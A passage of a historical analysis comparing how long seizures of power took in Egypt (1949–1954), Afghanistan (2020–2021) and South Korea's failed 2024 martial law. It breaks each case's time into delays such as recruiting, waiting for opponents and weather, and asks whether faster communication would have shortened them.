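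The officers announced that parties could return and that they would leave politics. In response, transport workers went on strike and peasants came into Cairo to protest. On 29 March Nasser cancelled the plan, citing popular demand. Between April and June the government arrested or dismissed hundreds of Naguib's supporters in the army. After a member of the Brotherhood tried to shoot him in October, Nasser arrested thousands more people and removed Naguib on 14 November. No soldiers rose to defend Naguib, although the cavalry had protested within about a day of his fall in February.

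### Recruiting or waiting?

The count ends with Naguib's removal because until then he might have brought back the political parties and sent the officers back to their barracks. If that chance had already gone by 29 March 1954, the count is 230 days shorter. The table's middle column assumes that the coup could have worked as soon as the officers were ready, while the right-hand column assumes that it had to wait until the Cairo fire had discredited the government.

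| Kind of delay | Days, if readiness set the date | Days, if the coup needed the Cairo fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting delay | About 1,065 | About 110 |
| Deliberation delay (planning from May 1952) | About 69 | About 69 |
| Opponent wait | 0 | 955 |
| **Total to the coup** | **1,134** | **1,134** |
| Acceptance wait after the coup | 844 | 844 |
| **Total to settled control** | **1,978** | **1,978** |

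There is a good case for the right-hand column. The Wafd won the 1950 election decisively, so a coup that year would have overthrown a newly elected government. The officers still feared the party in 1952, even though it was out of office and in disgrace. By then parliament had been dissolved and cabinets were lasting weeks.

But the officers' behaviour suggests that recruiting was the main delay. Nasser held back in 1950 and 1951 because he thought the group wasn't ready. Seddik, whose early move mattered so much, joined only in 1951, and Sadat late that year. Public anger was already pushing Nasser to act in October 1951, so he was unlikely to be waiting for it to grow. Even after the fire, he ordered a plan only when he feared arrest.

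Recruiting therefore probably held up the coup until late 1951, or for roughly two and a half of the three years. The officers spent little of the remaining time waiting for the monarchy to lose support, since the fire came within months and they then took another six months to move. They didn't need all six, because when Farouk dissolved the club's board they were able to act in a week. A faster conspiracy might have taken Cairo in 1950, but it would then have faced a much stronger Wafd and could have lost some of the saved time after the coup.

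## The Taliban's return to power, 2020–2021

Unlike the Free Officers, who spent three years building a secret network, the Taliban already had an army and fought in the open. It still took them 533 days after their agreement with the United States to enter Kabul, on 15 August 2021. Slow communication explains almost none of that time, because they could reach their own commanders and the enemy's by mobile phone.

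The Taliban, an Islamist movement drawn mainly from Afghanistan's Pashtuns, governed most of the country in the late 1990s. A US-led invasion removed them in 2001, and they later took up arms against the republic that replaced them. The count starts on 29 February 2020, when they signed an agreement with the United States in Doha, the capital of Qatar. This start is less natural than in the other cases, because the Taliban had wanted to return to power for years. Starting in 2001 would make the count almost twenty years, and that year is no better as the date of a decision, because the Taliban's leader offered to surrender and many fighters went home, as Clark (2021) recounts in *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*. The Doha agreement has a definite date, and it gave the Taliban good reason to expect that their strongest enemy would leave.

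| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The United States and the Taliban sign the Doha agreement | 0 |
| Early September 2020 | The Afghan government finishes releasing 5,000 Taliban prisoners | About 185 |
| 14 April 2021 | President Biden announces a full withdrawal by 11 September | 410 |
| 1 May 2021 | The Doha deadline passes, and the final withdrawal begins | 427 |
| 2 July 2021 | US forces leave Bagram, their main air base | 489 |
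| 14 July 2021 | The Taliban hold just over half of all district centres | 501 |
| 6 August 2021 | The first provincial capital falls | 524 |
| 15 August 2021 | The Taliban enter Kabul | 533 |
| 6 September 2021 | The Taliban capture the last provincial capital, in Panjshir | 555 |

### Holding back from the Americans

At Doha the United States promised to withdraw all its troops and contractors by 1 May 2021. The Taliban promised not to attack US forces and to open talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in the Doha negotiations. The Taliban remained free to attack Afghan soldiers. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (Schroden, 2021) reports that Taliban attacks rose to 45% above the 2019 level.

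The Taliban were more careful with the Americans. Clark, of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, thinks they raised the violence gradually to find out how much they could do without provoking US airstrikes. In autumn 2020 they attacked the southern cities of Lashkargah and Kandahar, and US aircraft helped drive them back. US forces had also helped retake the northern city of Kunduz in 2015, after the Taliban had held it for 15 days, and had intervened at Ghazni in 2018.

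The Taliban's leaders seem to have learned from this. Local commanders told tribal officials that they had orders to stop short of taking Panjwai, a district next to Kandahar city, until they saw how the peace talks went. This comes from a press report cited in *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog.

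In March 2021 the Taliban threatened to resume attacks on foreign troops if they stayed beyond 1 May. Joe Biden, the new US president, decided to withdraw without conditions but more slowly, so foreign troops stayed past the deadline. The Taliban still largely left them alone. Attacking them would have risked drawing the United States back into a war it was abandoning.

This was an opponent wait by all three tests. The Taliban were waiting for the Americans to leave, the US government controlled the date, and if the Taliban had moved faster, they would have faced the same aircraft over Lashkargah. Their negotiating had helped bring about the departure, but they couldn't speed it up any further.

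The Taliban also used the time to strengthen their position. Many of the 5,000 released prisoners went back to fighting, some as commanders. By early 2021, Schroden estimates, Taliban-controlled areas effectively surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals, and the Taliban had cut many of the roads that supplied the army.

### What the Afghan army lost

The withdrawal affected the Afghan army more than one would expect from the number of departing soldiers. US aircraft dropped 7,423 weapons in 2019 but 1,631 in 2020, with almost half of the 2020 total falling in the two months before the Doha agreement. The army was scattered over hundreds of checkpoints, many of which it could supply only by air. The Afghan air force depended on foreign contractors for repairs. Afghans could do most of the maintenance on their old Mi-17 helicopters, but the United States had been replacing these with Black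 Hawks. SIGAR found that because of this change, the air force would not be self-sufficient until 2030 at the earliest.

About three-quarters of the US-funded aircraft maintainers left between April and June 2021. The former army chief Haibatullah Alizai told SIGAR that contractors had been able to repair a Black Hawk within 24 hours. After June, a Black Hawk that needed repair had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Another general, Sami Sadat, said 60% of the Black Hawks were unable to fly within months of the contractors leaving. Isolated units ran out of ammunition, food and water, and wounded soldiers died because nobody could fetch them.

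President Ashraf Ghani made matters worse by changing commanders in the middle of the crisis. Sharan (2022) found in *What Went Wrong* that the interior ministry, which ran the police, replaced or reshuffled 35 of its 68 most senior officials between March and June 2021. Clark adds that Ghani replaced more than half of the district police chiefs and almost all the army's corps commanders that year. Several people who knew the government thought he feared a coup more than he feared the Taliban.

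Biden blamed the Afghan army for refusing to fight. Schroden disagrees, citing fierce battles in many provinces and unofficial reports in early June of up to 100 Afghans killed or wounded each day. SIGAR ranks the US withdrawal first among the short-term causes, while Sharan focuses on Ghani's appointments. The US defence and state departments mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, so its account relies heavily on former Afghan officials, who have reputations to protect.

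Both the US withdrawal and the Afghan government's weakness seem to have mattered. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the government they had supported survived for three years and fell only after Moscow stopped funding it. In 2021, the government fell while US money was still arriving.

### Surrender by telephone

The Taliban took much of Afghanistan by persuading its defenders to go home. They began offering deals in early 2020, according to a Press Herald report published as Kabul fell. They first offered low-ranking officials in villages money for weapons, in deals that Afghan officials often described as ceasefires. The Taliban then moved on to districts and finally to provincial capitals.

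The Irish Times' *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender* describes how this worked in Laghman, an eastern province, in May 2021. Fighters surrounded seven outposts where ammunition was low and some police had gone five months without pay. A different group of village elders for each outpost told its commanders that no reinforcements were coming and promised that nobody would be killed. After ten days all seven had surrendered, and at least 120 men left safely.

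Elsewhere, Taliban committees called commanders, and sometimes their families. One district police chief received more than ten calls before he gave up his post. Men who surrendered often got about $130 and civilian clothes, but first they had to promise on video not to rejoin the army. The Taliban threatened to kill anyone who broke that promise. One police commander in Laghman told a reporter that he would never surrender, and the Taliban overran his nine-man outpost four days later.

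These talks count as recruiting delay, since the Taliban could not advance until the commanders stood aside. The talks became much faster over the summer. In Paktia, in the south-east, 11 of 14 districts fell within six days in late June and early July (Ruttig and Asadullah 2021, *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat*). In August the Taliban agreed a deal in Herat, a major western city, in a single night. The governor, senior security officials and hundreds of troops were among those who surrendered.

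Commanders' expectations changed between May and August, although their phones were no faster. In May a commander might still hope for reinforcements, but by August he had watched dozens of neighbouring garrisons surrender. As in Singh's account of coups, each officer wanted to avoid being the last on the losing side. A Kabul official who heard that a senior colleague had surrendered in Herat asked, "If he does that, what should I do?" Taliban spokesmen posted pictures and claims of captured buildings and weapons on Twitter, and the press reported defeats as they happened.

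Fast news also spread confusion. The Taliban falsely told soldiers that the United States had secretly agreed to hand over their district. In some places police believed this and left, and nearby soldiers then fled because they thought the police had made a deal without them.

### From the first city to Kabul

On 1 May the government still held every provincial capital and all but 31 district centres. By 14 July the Taliban had taken and kept 197 more centres, most of them since mid-June, according to Clark's *Menace, Negotiation, Attack* (2021). They started in the north, where resistance to them had been strongest in the 1990s, and took border crossings that earned the government much of its customs revenue.

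The Taliban had not yet captured a provincial capital. Some observers thought they were waiting for the last foreign troops to leave. US officials had recorded a verbal promise by the Taliban not to attack major cities, which supports this idea, although they did not keep the promise. At the end of July the Taliban attacked the airports at Kandahar and Herat. On 6 August they took Zaranj, in the south-west, and within ten days they held 33 of the 34 provinces.

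General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, said he saw nothing that indicated a collapse in 11 days. But Schroden argues that the collapse took months, if not years. Afghan troops also described a slow breakdown that began well before Kabul fell, in interviews published by The Independent. The cities fell quickly because the Taliban had already surrounded many of them and worn down their defenders.

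Kabul fell partly by accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Surprise, panic and fateful choices* (2021) reconstructs the day from interviews. On 14 August Ghani reluctantly agreed to step aside for an interim government while the Taliban stayed outside the city. The next day an adviser told him, apparently wrongly, that fighters were already searching the palace for him. He left by helicopter without telling his vice-presidents or the Americans.

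Muhammad Nasir Haqqani, a Taliban commander, had been waiting at the edge of Kabul for several hours when he received a message on his phone that the government had gone and he should enter. He and his men reached the centre within an hour and the palace by late afternoon. He said they had never thought they would take the city so quickly.

The planned transition might have kept the Taliban outside Kabul for about two weeks. Sharan doubts they would have honoured it with the capital within reach. The Taliban's political chief, Abdul Ghani Baradar, also raised the option of the US military securing the city, but the military declined and asked only for the airport until 31 August.

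### The fighting season

Afghan wars have traditionally slowed in winter and resumed in spring. The Taliban's offensive began on 1 May, which Schroden places near the start of the fighting season. But 1 May was also the Doha deadline and the day the final US withdrawal began, and it came only 17 days after Biden's announcement. The date alone doesn't show which of these influenced the timing.

The previous winter gives better evidence. The United Nations counted more civilian casualties in the last three months of 2020 than in the same months of any other year since it began systematic records in 2009. The Taliban launched offensives on Lashkargah and Kandahar that autumn, when fighting normally winds down. They also did not wait for May after Biden's announcement. Schroden notes violence in 24 of the 34 provinces before the end of April.

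Weather therefore delayed the Taliban by at most the 17 days between the announcement and 1 May, and probably not at all. But a nationwide campaign in midwinter would have been harder than attacks around two southern cities, so winter might have been the next obstacle if the Americans had left in November 2020 instead of in spring.

### Could the Taliban have taken Kabul earlier?

Even if the Taliban had moved faster, they could hardly have taken and held Kabul in 2020, because the United States could still bomb any force that gathered around a city, as it did that autumn. More surrender deals would not have prevented the airstrikes. The deals would also have been harder to get, because many Afghan soldiers began to consider them only when they believed the Americans were leaving.

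After Biden announced the US withdrawal, moving faster could have helped the Taliban. They seem to have been short of fighters in places. In Laghman they agreed a 30-day ceasefire in one district on 17 May and moved forces to another, where five outposts surrendered two days later. With more negotiators and better coordination, they might have reached more garrisons at once. They would still have needed enough visible victories to convince the remaining garrisons to surrender. Waiting also had an advantage, because the Afghan air force was losing aircraft every week.

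Nobody knows when the United States would have stopped defending Kabul. In May, it no longer answered Taliban attacks with heavy air strikes as it had in earlier years, which suggests that the danger to the Taliban from US strikes had largely passed by then. But an assault on the capital while thousands of US troops were still in the country might have changed Biden's mind about withdrawing. The middle column assumes that the Taliban were free to move on Kabul from the day he announced the withdrawal, and the right-hand column assumes that they had to wait until US forces left Bagram.

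| Kind of delay | Days, if the announcement was enough | Days, if US forces had to leave Bagram |
|---|---|---|
| Message delay | About 0 | About 0 |
| Recruiting delay and transport (surrender deals, fighting and movement) | 106–123 | 44 |
| Opponent wait | 410 | 489 |
| Weather wait | 0–17 | 0 |
| **Total to Kabul** | **533** | **533** |
| Campaign in Panjshir | 22 | 22 |
| **Total to settled control** | **555** | **555** |

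Waiting for their opponents took between 77% and 92% of the time the Taliban needed to reach Kabul. An organiser who could persuade and move people instantly might have saved between six weeks and four months. The lower figure is more plausible because the Taliban needed some of that time for the Afghan army to run out of supplies and lose hope.

Speed still helped the Taliban in August, because it left the government no time to recover. In June, US intelligence agencies expected the government to last at least six months. On the day before Kabul fell, Alizai presented a plan to revive the army's broken corps in two weeks and consolidate them over another four months, with US air support.

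### Recognition since 2021

The count ends on 6 September 2021, when the Taliban captured the capital of Panjshir, a mountainous province north of Kabul where a resistance movement had held out for three weeks. The Taliban named an interim government the next day. By the end of the year no other group controlled territory, although the local branch of Islamic State kept bombing mosques and killing Taliban members.

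Foreign governments were slower to accept the result. Aid worth more than 40% of the economy stopped almost immediately, and the Taliban could not access the country's foreign reserves. By the end of 2021, no state had recognised them, not even Pakistan, which had sheltered them for years.

Russia became the first country to formally recognise the Taliban government in July 2025. In November 2026 it was still the only one, according to Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted Taliban ambassadors without formally recognising the government. Ambassadors from China, Uzbekistan, the Emirates, Qatar and Belarus have presented credentials in Kabul. Norway, Nicaragua and other countries have appointed ambassadors who live outside Afghanistan, which lets them deal with the Taliban without reopening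 an embassy, according to Prokerala's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026).

Before recognizing the Taliban, many Western governments want changes on human rights, especially for women and girls, whom the Taliban have barred from secondary and higher education. The Taliban could probably shorten the wait by giving way, but they have had little need to. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* concludes that they have learned they can gain a great deal abroad without concessions, though they still lack Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations. At home, better tax and customs collection has kept the state running without the lost aid, according to The Week's *Afghanistan five years on* (2026). If a seizure of power needed wide recognition to be complete, this one would still be unfinished more than five years after the Taliban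 entered Kabul. Under the definition of settled control used here, the wait for recognition adds no time, because no rival has been able to use the lack of recognition to retake the country.

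## South Korea's failed martial law, 2023–2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted to end martial law about two and a half hours later, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. Fast communication helped Yoon's opponents at least as much as it helped him, whereas mobile phones had helped the Taliban persuade garrisons to surrender.

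Yoon was already president, so this was an attempted self-coup, in which a leader in office illegally takes powers that belong to someone else. The opposition Democratic Party had a majority in the National Assembly and had used it to impeach officials and cut the budget. Yoon's approval rating had fallen as low as 17%.

### The night of 3–4 December

| Korean time | Event | Minutes after the broadcast |
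|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television | 0 |
| Shortly before midnight | Helicopters bring special forces to the Assembly | About 80 |
| 00:24 | The special forces commander orders his men to remove lawmakers | 117 |
| 01:02 | 190 lawmakers vote to lift martial law | 155 |
| 04:30 | Yoon and his cabinet lift it | 363 |

Yoon seems to have started about half an hour late. The trial court found that the planned start was about 22:00, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*. Yoon called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he had told them his decision without inviting discussion, according to Newsday's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). An appeal court thought he was probably trying to meet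 the minimum legal requirements, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). Waiting for enough ministers may explain the delay.

Yoon's decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police restricted access to the Assembly grounds, and special forces had orders to keep people out and remove those inside. Arrest teams had a list of fourteen names. Their first targets were the Assembly's speaker, the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's party.

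Lee live-streamed himself climbing a fence to get in and vote, according to JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025). Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes lawmakers and citizens barricading the entrances against the troops. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to lift martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift it if a majority of all 300 members demands this. Yoon took almost three and a half hours to comply, while some of the planners looked for a way around the vote.

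The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Both sides appealed. In October prosecutors again asked for the death penalty, according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). The hearings ended on 5 November, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports.

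### Two days of planning or more than a year?

Cho Eun-suk, the special counsel who investigated President Yoon, concluded that preparations for martial law had begun by October 2023 (Yoon Min-sik, *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*, 2025). The trial court found that Yoon decided to declare it on 1 December 2024, two days before he announced it on television.

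Cho's team relied heavily on a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. It listed steps for imposing martial law, politicians to detain and appointments of generals. According to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026), the team compared these appointments with those the defence ministry actually made around October 2023 and concluded that Yoon had started planning martial law before then.

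The trial court could not date the notebook. It also thought that the remarks Yoon made over meals about emergency measures could have been mere complaints, and that the measures taken under martial law were "too crude and poorly prepared" to have come from long planning.

The last of these reasons is weak, because people can prepare for a year and still do it badly. The remarks are also harder to dismiss than the court suggests, because at least one listener took Yoon seriously. At a dinner in March 2024, Yoon reportedly said he would declare martial law soon. The defence minister, Shin Won-sik, objected and afterwards contacted two of the others involved to discuss how to prevent it. But the court's doubts about the notebook are reasonable, and another court refused to admit it as evidence in a separate case about drones.

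Part of the disagreement arises because the trial court was dating Yoon's decision to send the army to stop the Assembly from working. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges treated this as the decisive act and held that an unlawful declaration of martial law was not in itself insurrection. Yoon could have decided in December to use the army this way after considering martial law for much longer.

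Two courts have now found that Yoon approved drone flights over North Korea in October 2024 to create the conditions for martial law, so he had probably thought of declaring it before 1 December. Autumn 2024 is therefore the best-supported starting point. Much of the case for October 2023 depends on an undated notebook, though that date may still turn out to be right.

### Choosing commanders without telling them the plan

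As president, Yoon could appoint the people he needed instead of searching for sympathetic officers one at a time, as Nasser had, but getting them in place still took him months. Shin objected in March, but Yoon kept him as defence minister until September, then moved him to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a friend since high school. Kim's indictment lists about ten meetings on martial law from March onwards. According to the special counsel, Yoon, Kim and the heads of the special forces and military counterintelligence worked out the details on 9 November.

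Noh was also recruiting. He obtained personal data on military intelligence agents to staff a secret unit that would investigate alleged election fraud. The Supreme Court upheld his two-year sentence for this in May 2026 (Financial News, 2026).

All of this counts as recruiting delay, and a faster organiser could have shortened it. But suddenly replacing several commanders would have attracted attention, as even Yoon's slower changes did. In September 2024 opposition politicians warned publicly that Kim's appointment was preparation for martial law. Yoon's office called the claim groundless, and Kim dismissed the idea at his confirmation hearing by asking, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

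Yoon had put people he trusted in the right jobs, but neither he nor Kim had made sure what they would do when the order came. The trial court found that Kim only hinted to commanders about their missions, partly for secrecy and partly because they might resist. They guessed what he meant and half expected that nothing would come of it. The national and Seoul police chiefs learned of the plan only on the day martial law was declared.

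### Drones over Pyongyang

South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The country faced none of these in the autumn of 2024, and a North Korean attack was the most obvious way one might arise. Waiting for an attack would have been an opponent wait, and according to prosecutors, Yoon tried to shorten it by provoking the North.

In October 2024 South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang. Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had sent south that year. In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court rejected this explanation and sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison. According to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026), the court reasoned that Kim had ordered flights even when no balloons were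 coming, and had repeatedly overruled objections from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The court found that Yoon had needed a pretext for martial law from September 2024.

On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's sentence to 23 years. It agreed that he had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026), but it interpreted the crime of "benefiting the enemy" more narrowly. The prosecution had to show actual damage to the country's military interests, and the risk of a clash was not enough. The judges left the legality of martial law to the insurrection trial (박, *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*, 2026). Neither side had said that day whether it would appeal.

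The drone flights raised tensions sharply but led to no fighting, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Provoking North Korea gave Yoon some influence over how long he waited for a pretext, but North Korea could still decline to react. The Bolsheviks were luckier in 1917, when Kerensky raided their press unprompted and gave them a pretext.

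Yoon eventually declared martial law without an attack to cite, and had to justify it by citing impeachments and budget cuts instead. A real attack might have made soldiers more willing to obey and lawmakers slower to object. A faster organiser might have tried more provocations in the same weeks, at a greater risk of starting a war.

The table shows how much the start date matters. Dates given only by month again count as the 15th.

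| Where the time went | Days, if planning began on 1 December 2024 | Days, if it began in September 2024 | Days, if it began in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting delay, up to Kim's appointment | 0 | 0 | About 327 |
| Opponent wait, overlapping with further preparation | 0 | About 77 | About 86 |
| Final preparations and the night itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total to collapse** | **3** | **About 80** | **About 416** |

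The overlapping period is hard to divide between waiting and planning. The organisers hoped for a North Korean response, but they were still making plans in November, so it is unclear whether they would have been ready for an attack in October.

### Why it failed

Yoon denies that his martial law failed. In his final statement to the appeal court, he said he had expected the Assembly to lift it and had sent troops only to keep order, as the journalist 최 reported in *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐…내란죄 될 수 없다"* (2026). Yoon also denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out, pointing out that the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, gave that order at 00:24, seven minutes before Yoon and Kwak spoke on a call. The timing may help Yoon argue that Kwak's order did not come from him, but it does little to explain the decree that banned the Assembly from meeting or the teams sent to arrest its leaders.

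Poor planning is the simplest explanation for the failure. *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, calls the attempt a "poorly-planned power grab". The police closed the Assembly, relaxed the restrictions and then closed it again. The planners also had not expected such a quick vote, since they began looking for countermeasures only after it.

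The soldiers and police also hesitated. The head of the Assembly's police guard restricted access but quietly let some lawmakers through. Kwak's men had 38 minutes between his order and the vote but did not clear the building. Some of this restraint came from Yoon, who had ordered the troops not to carry live ammunition. Better planning would have prevented the confusion at the gates, but it might not have made soldiers willing to drag out elected politicians in front of cameras.

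Their hesitation mattered because the Assembly could meet at once. England's Convention had taken 24 days to assemble in 1689, but South Korea's lawmakers needed only 155 minutes to hear the news, get past the police and vote. They also had a clear legal power to demand an end to martial law. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 constitution that worked. If coups are coordination games, as Singh argues, the public vote of 190 to 0 also let every wavering officer see which side was winning.

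The crowd gave the lawmakers time to vote. The Constitutional Court said that the vote was possible "thanks to the people", as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *All Justices Unanimously Decide to Remove President Yoon from Office*. The court also credited soldiers and police for carrying out their orders passively. The crowd's success depended on that passivity, since unarmed citizens can keep soldiers out of a building only if the soldiers are unwilling to hurt them.

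The reluctance to use force seems the most important of these explanations. Even a muddled plan might have cleared the assembly chamber if the soldiers had been prepared to shoot. The quick vote then turned a delay of a few hours into a defeat, because it gave everyone involved a lawful reason to stop.

### Would faster execution have worked?

The first part of the night was a race. Let A be the time Yoon's forces needed to seal the Assembly, D the time his opponents needed to gather a majority inside and vote, and h any head start his forces had before the alarm. He could stop the vote if

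A − h < D.

D was 155 minutes at most. Faster communication shortens both A and D, so it doesn't necessarily help the attacker. Secrecy protected Yoon's plan, but it meant that most of his own side had received only hints before his broadcast. The broadcast alerted them at the same moment as his opponents, so he lost most of his head start.

The blockade failed by a fairly small margin. The motion needed 151 votes and got 190, so keeping out 40 more lawmakers would have defeated it. If the police had closed every entrance at 22:27 and kept them closed, they could plausibly have prevented a vote that night. Lawmakers might then have met elsewhere, though Yoon would have disputed the result.

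Even if Yoon had prevented the vote, he would still have been far from secure control. His troops would have had to hold the building for days against a growing crowd, without live ammunition. They would have been doing so for a president whom 58% of the public had wanted to resign or face impeachment in a November survey. Faster orders would not have made the soldiers more willing to hold the building, and opponents with their own AI tools might also have organised faster.

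Moving troops before declaring martial law would have helped Yoon more than moving them faster afterwards, and he seems to have known this. The special counsel quotes him telling the head of the Capital Defence Command that he had wanted to move them beforehand, "but everyone opposed it".

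## What the six cases show together

The six cases lasted between 3 and 2,775 days, and the kinds of delay varied as much as the totals. The table counts days up to settled control or, in South Korea, up to the collapse of martial law. Each range covers all the interpretations of that case discussed earlier. A high figure in one row often goes with a low figure in another, so the ranges in a column can't simply be added together.

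The letters show the basis for each entry, from most to least certain. A means dated documents, B means an estimate or a judgement, and C means a view about what would otherwise have happened. Recruiting and transport share a row because they happened together in Peru, where Pizarro's ships fetched his recruits, and in Afghanistan, where the Taliban negotiated with garrisons while surrounding them. A dash means the recruiting row includes the figure.

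| Days | England, 1688–1689 | Peru, 1529–1537 | Petrograd, 1917–1920 | Egypt, 1949–1954 | Afghanistan, 2020–2021 | South Korea, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 0–14 (B) | – | 0–1 (A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberation | 0 | – | 0–39 (C) | 69 (B) | 0 | – |
| Recruiting, transport and building | 33–182 (C) | 603–1,572 (C) | 2–17 (C) | 110–1,065 (C) | 44–123 (C) | 3–330 (B) |
| Waiting for opponents | 26–170 (C) | 1–843 (C) | 0–25 (C) | 0–955 (C) | 410–489 (C) | 0–86 (C) |
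| Weather | 29–34 (A) | 0–120 (C) | 0 | 0 | 0–17 (C) | 0 |
| Acceptance and later fighting | 38–52 (B) | 1,202–1,209 (B) | 1,104–1,106 (B) | 844 (B) | 22 (A) | 0 |
| **Total** | **289** | **2,775** | **1,146** | **1,978** | **555** | **3–416** |

Only three entries are graded A: Lenin's post, William's wait for the wind and the Taliban's last campaign. Together they come to at most 57 days. Almost all the large figures for the time before the capital fell depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

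### Which delays dominated

Afghanistan is the only case in which the same category dominates on every reading. The Taliban spent at least 77% of the time before they entered Kabul waiting for their opponents. In England, organiser's delay took from 14% to 78% of the 232 days before William entered London. Its share was 38% to 100% in Peru, 36% to 100% in Petrograd and 16% to 100% in Egypt.

These ranges are wide because they depend on whether the organisers needed an event that weakened their opponent. The events were Louis XIV's attack on Germany, the Inca civil war, the threat to send Petrograd's garrison to the front and the burning of Cairo, and each happened while the organisers were still recruiting, building or arguing. The organisers' main delay therefore overlapped with their wait for the event, so removing only one of them might have saved little time. For South Korea, the uncertainty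 comes mostly from the disputed start date.

The time needed after the capital fell shows a clearer pattern, with larger forces finishing sooner. William and the Taliban arrived with large armies and finished in 57 and 22 days respectively. Pizarro, the Bolsheviks and the Free Officers took the centre of power with much smaller forces, and each then needed two to three and a half years. A small force may capture a capital sooner, but it leaves more rivals to deal with later. Five cases can only suggest this, and the end dates are matters of judgement.

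Waiting probably helped the organisers in all five successful cases. It gave William a distracted France, Pizarro a divided empire and the Bolsheviks a rebellious garrison. It also left the Free Officers facing a weaker Wafd party and the Taliban facing a weaker air force. Yoon gained much less from it, because the pretext he wanted never came.

### Did faster messages shorten seizures?

William and Pizarro acted before the telegraph, and the other four organisers acted after it. The two early cases include both the fastest and the slowest route to settled control, at 289 and 2,775 days, and the three later successes fall between them. The Bolsheviks took their capital faster than anyone else, in 42 days, but they were already living there when they began.

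Slow messages delayed William by at most 14 days. Distance delayed Pizarro far longer, but mainly because he had to move men and horses, which a telegraph could not carry. Wenzlhuemer (2010) argues that the telegraph mattered less for its speed itself than for letting information travel faster than people and goods. Commanders could use it to direct ships and trains, but it did not make them any faster.

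The six cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of messages. The closest wider study is a dissertation by Cho (2023), *Nexus between Inter-state Communication Networks and International Conflicts*, which covers 1849 to 1914. Cho matched pairs of countries that gained a telegraph link with similar pairs that had none, and compared how often each fell into military disputes. The comparison used ten windows of between 3 and 21 years around the date of the link.

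When Cho matched linked pairs with similar pairs, the links had no robust effect on disputes in general. The linked pairs had seemed to become more peaceful after four to seven years, but only before matching. Minor clashes that stopped short of a show of force became slightly more likely after five years. Countries linked to Britain, Germany or the United States, which Cho treats as the hubs of the network, also had more disputes from the third year on.

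Cho adds that the hubs won 102 of 127 wars and credits their control of information. But the hubs were also among the richest and best-armed states in the world, so their record is weak evidence about the effect of telegraphs. The study measures whether disputes began and how far they escalated, but not how long they lasted, so it provides no evidence that faster messages made conflicts shorter.

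Diplomats' experience suggests that speed has drawbacks. In *Under the Wire*, a history of the telegraph in diplomacy, Nickles found that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions and that public opinion often pushed short crises towards war. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, he also found that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats abroad of their autonomy. A government that can send instructions within hours may still leave the decision to its diplomat. Among organisers of a seizure, faster messages can shorten a useful debate, as the one in Petrograd probably was.

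Wars became shorter in the century when the telegraph spread. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) compares 32 wars involving a great power between 1648 and 1789 with 18 between 1815 and 1913. The median length fell from four years to under ten months. Fearon links the fall to a shift from wars that were often strings of sieges against improved fortresses to wars decided by a few battles. The later period also began about thirty years before telegraph lines spread, so the telegraph can't explain all of the change.

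The trend looks weaker still over a longer period. Jack Levy, who collected the data Fearon used, covered five centuries in *War in the Modern Great Power System* (2014) and found that wars between great powers had become more serious in every respect except duration. Over those centuries, messages went from the speed of a horse to the speed of light. If message speed had mainly determined how long wars lasted, both comparisons should clearly show a large and lasting fall in duration.

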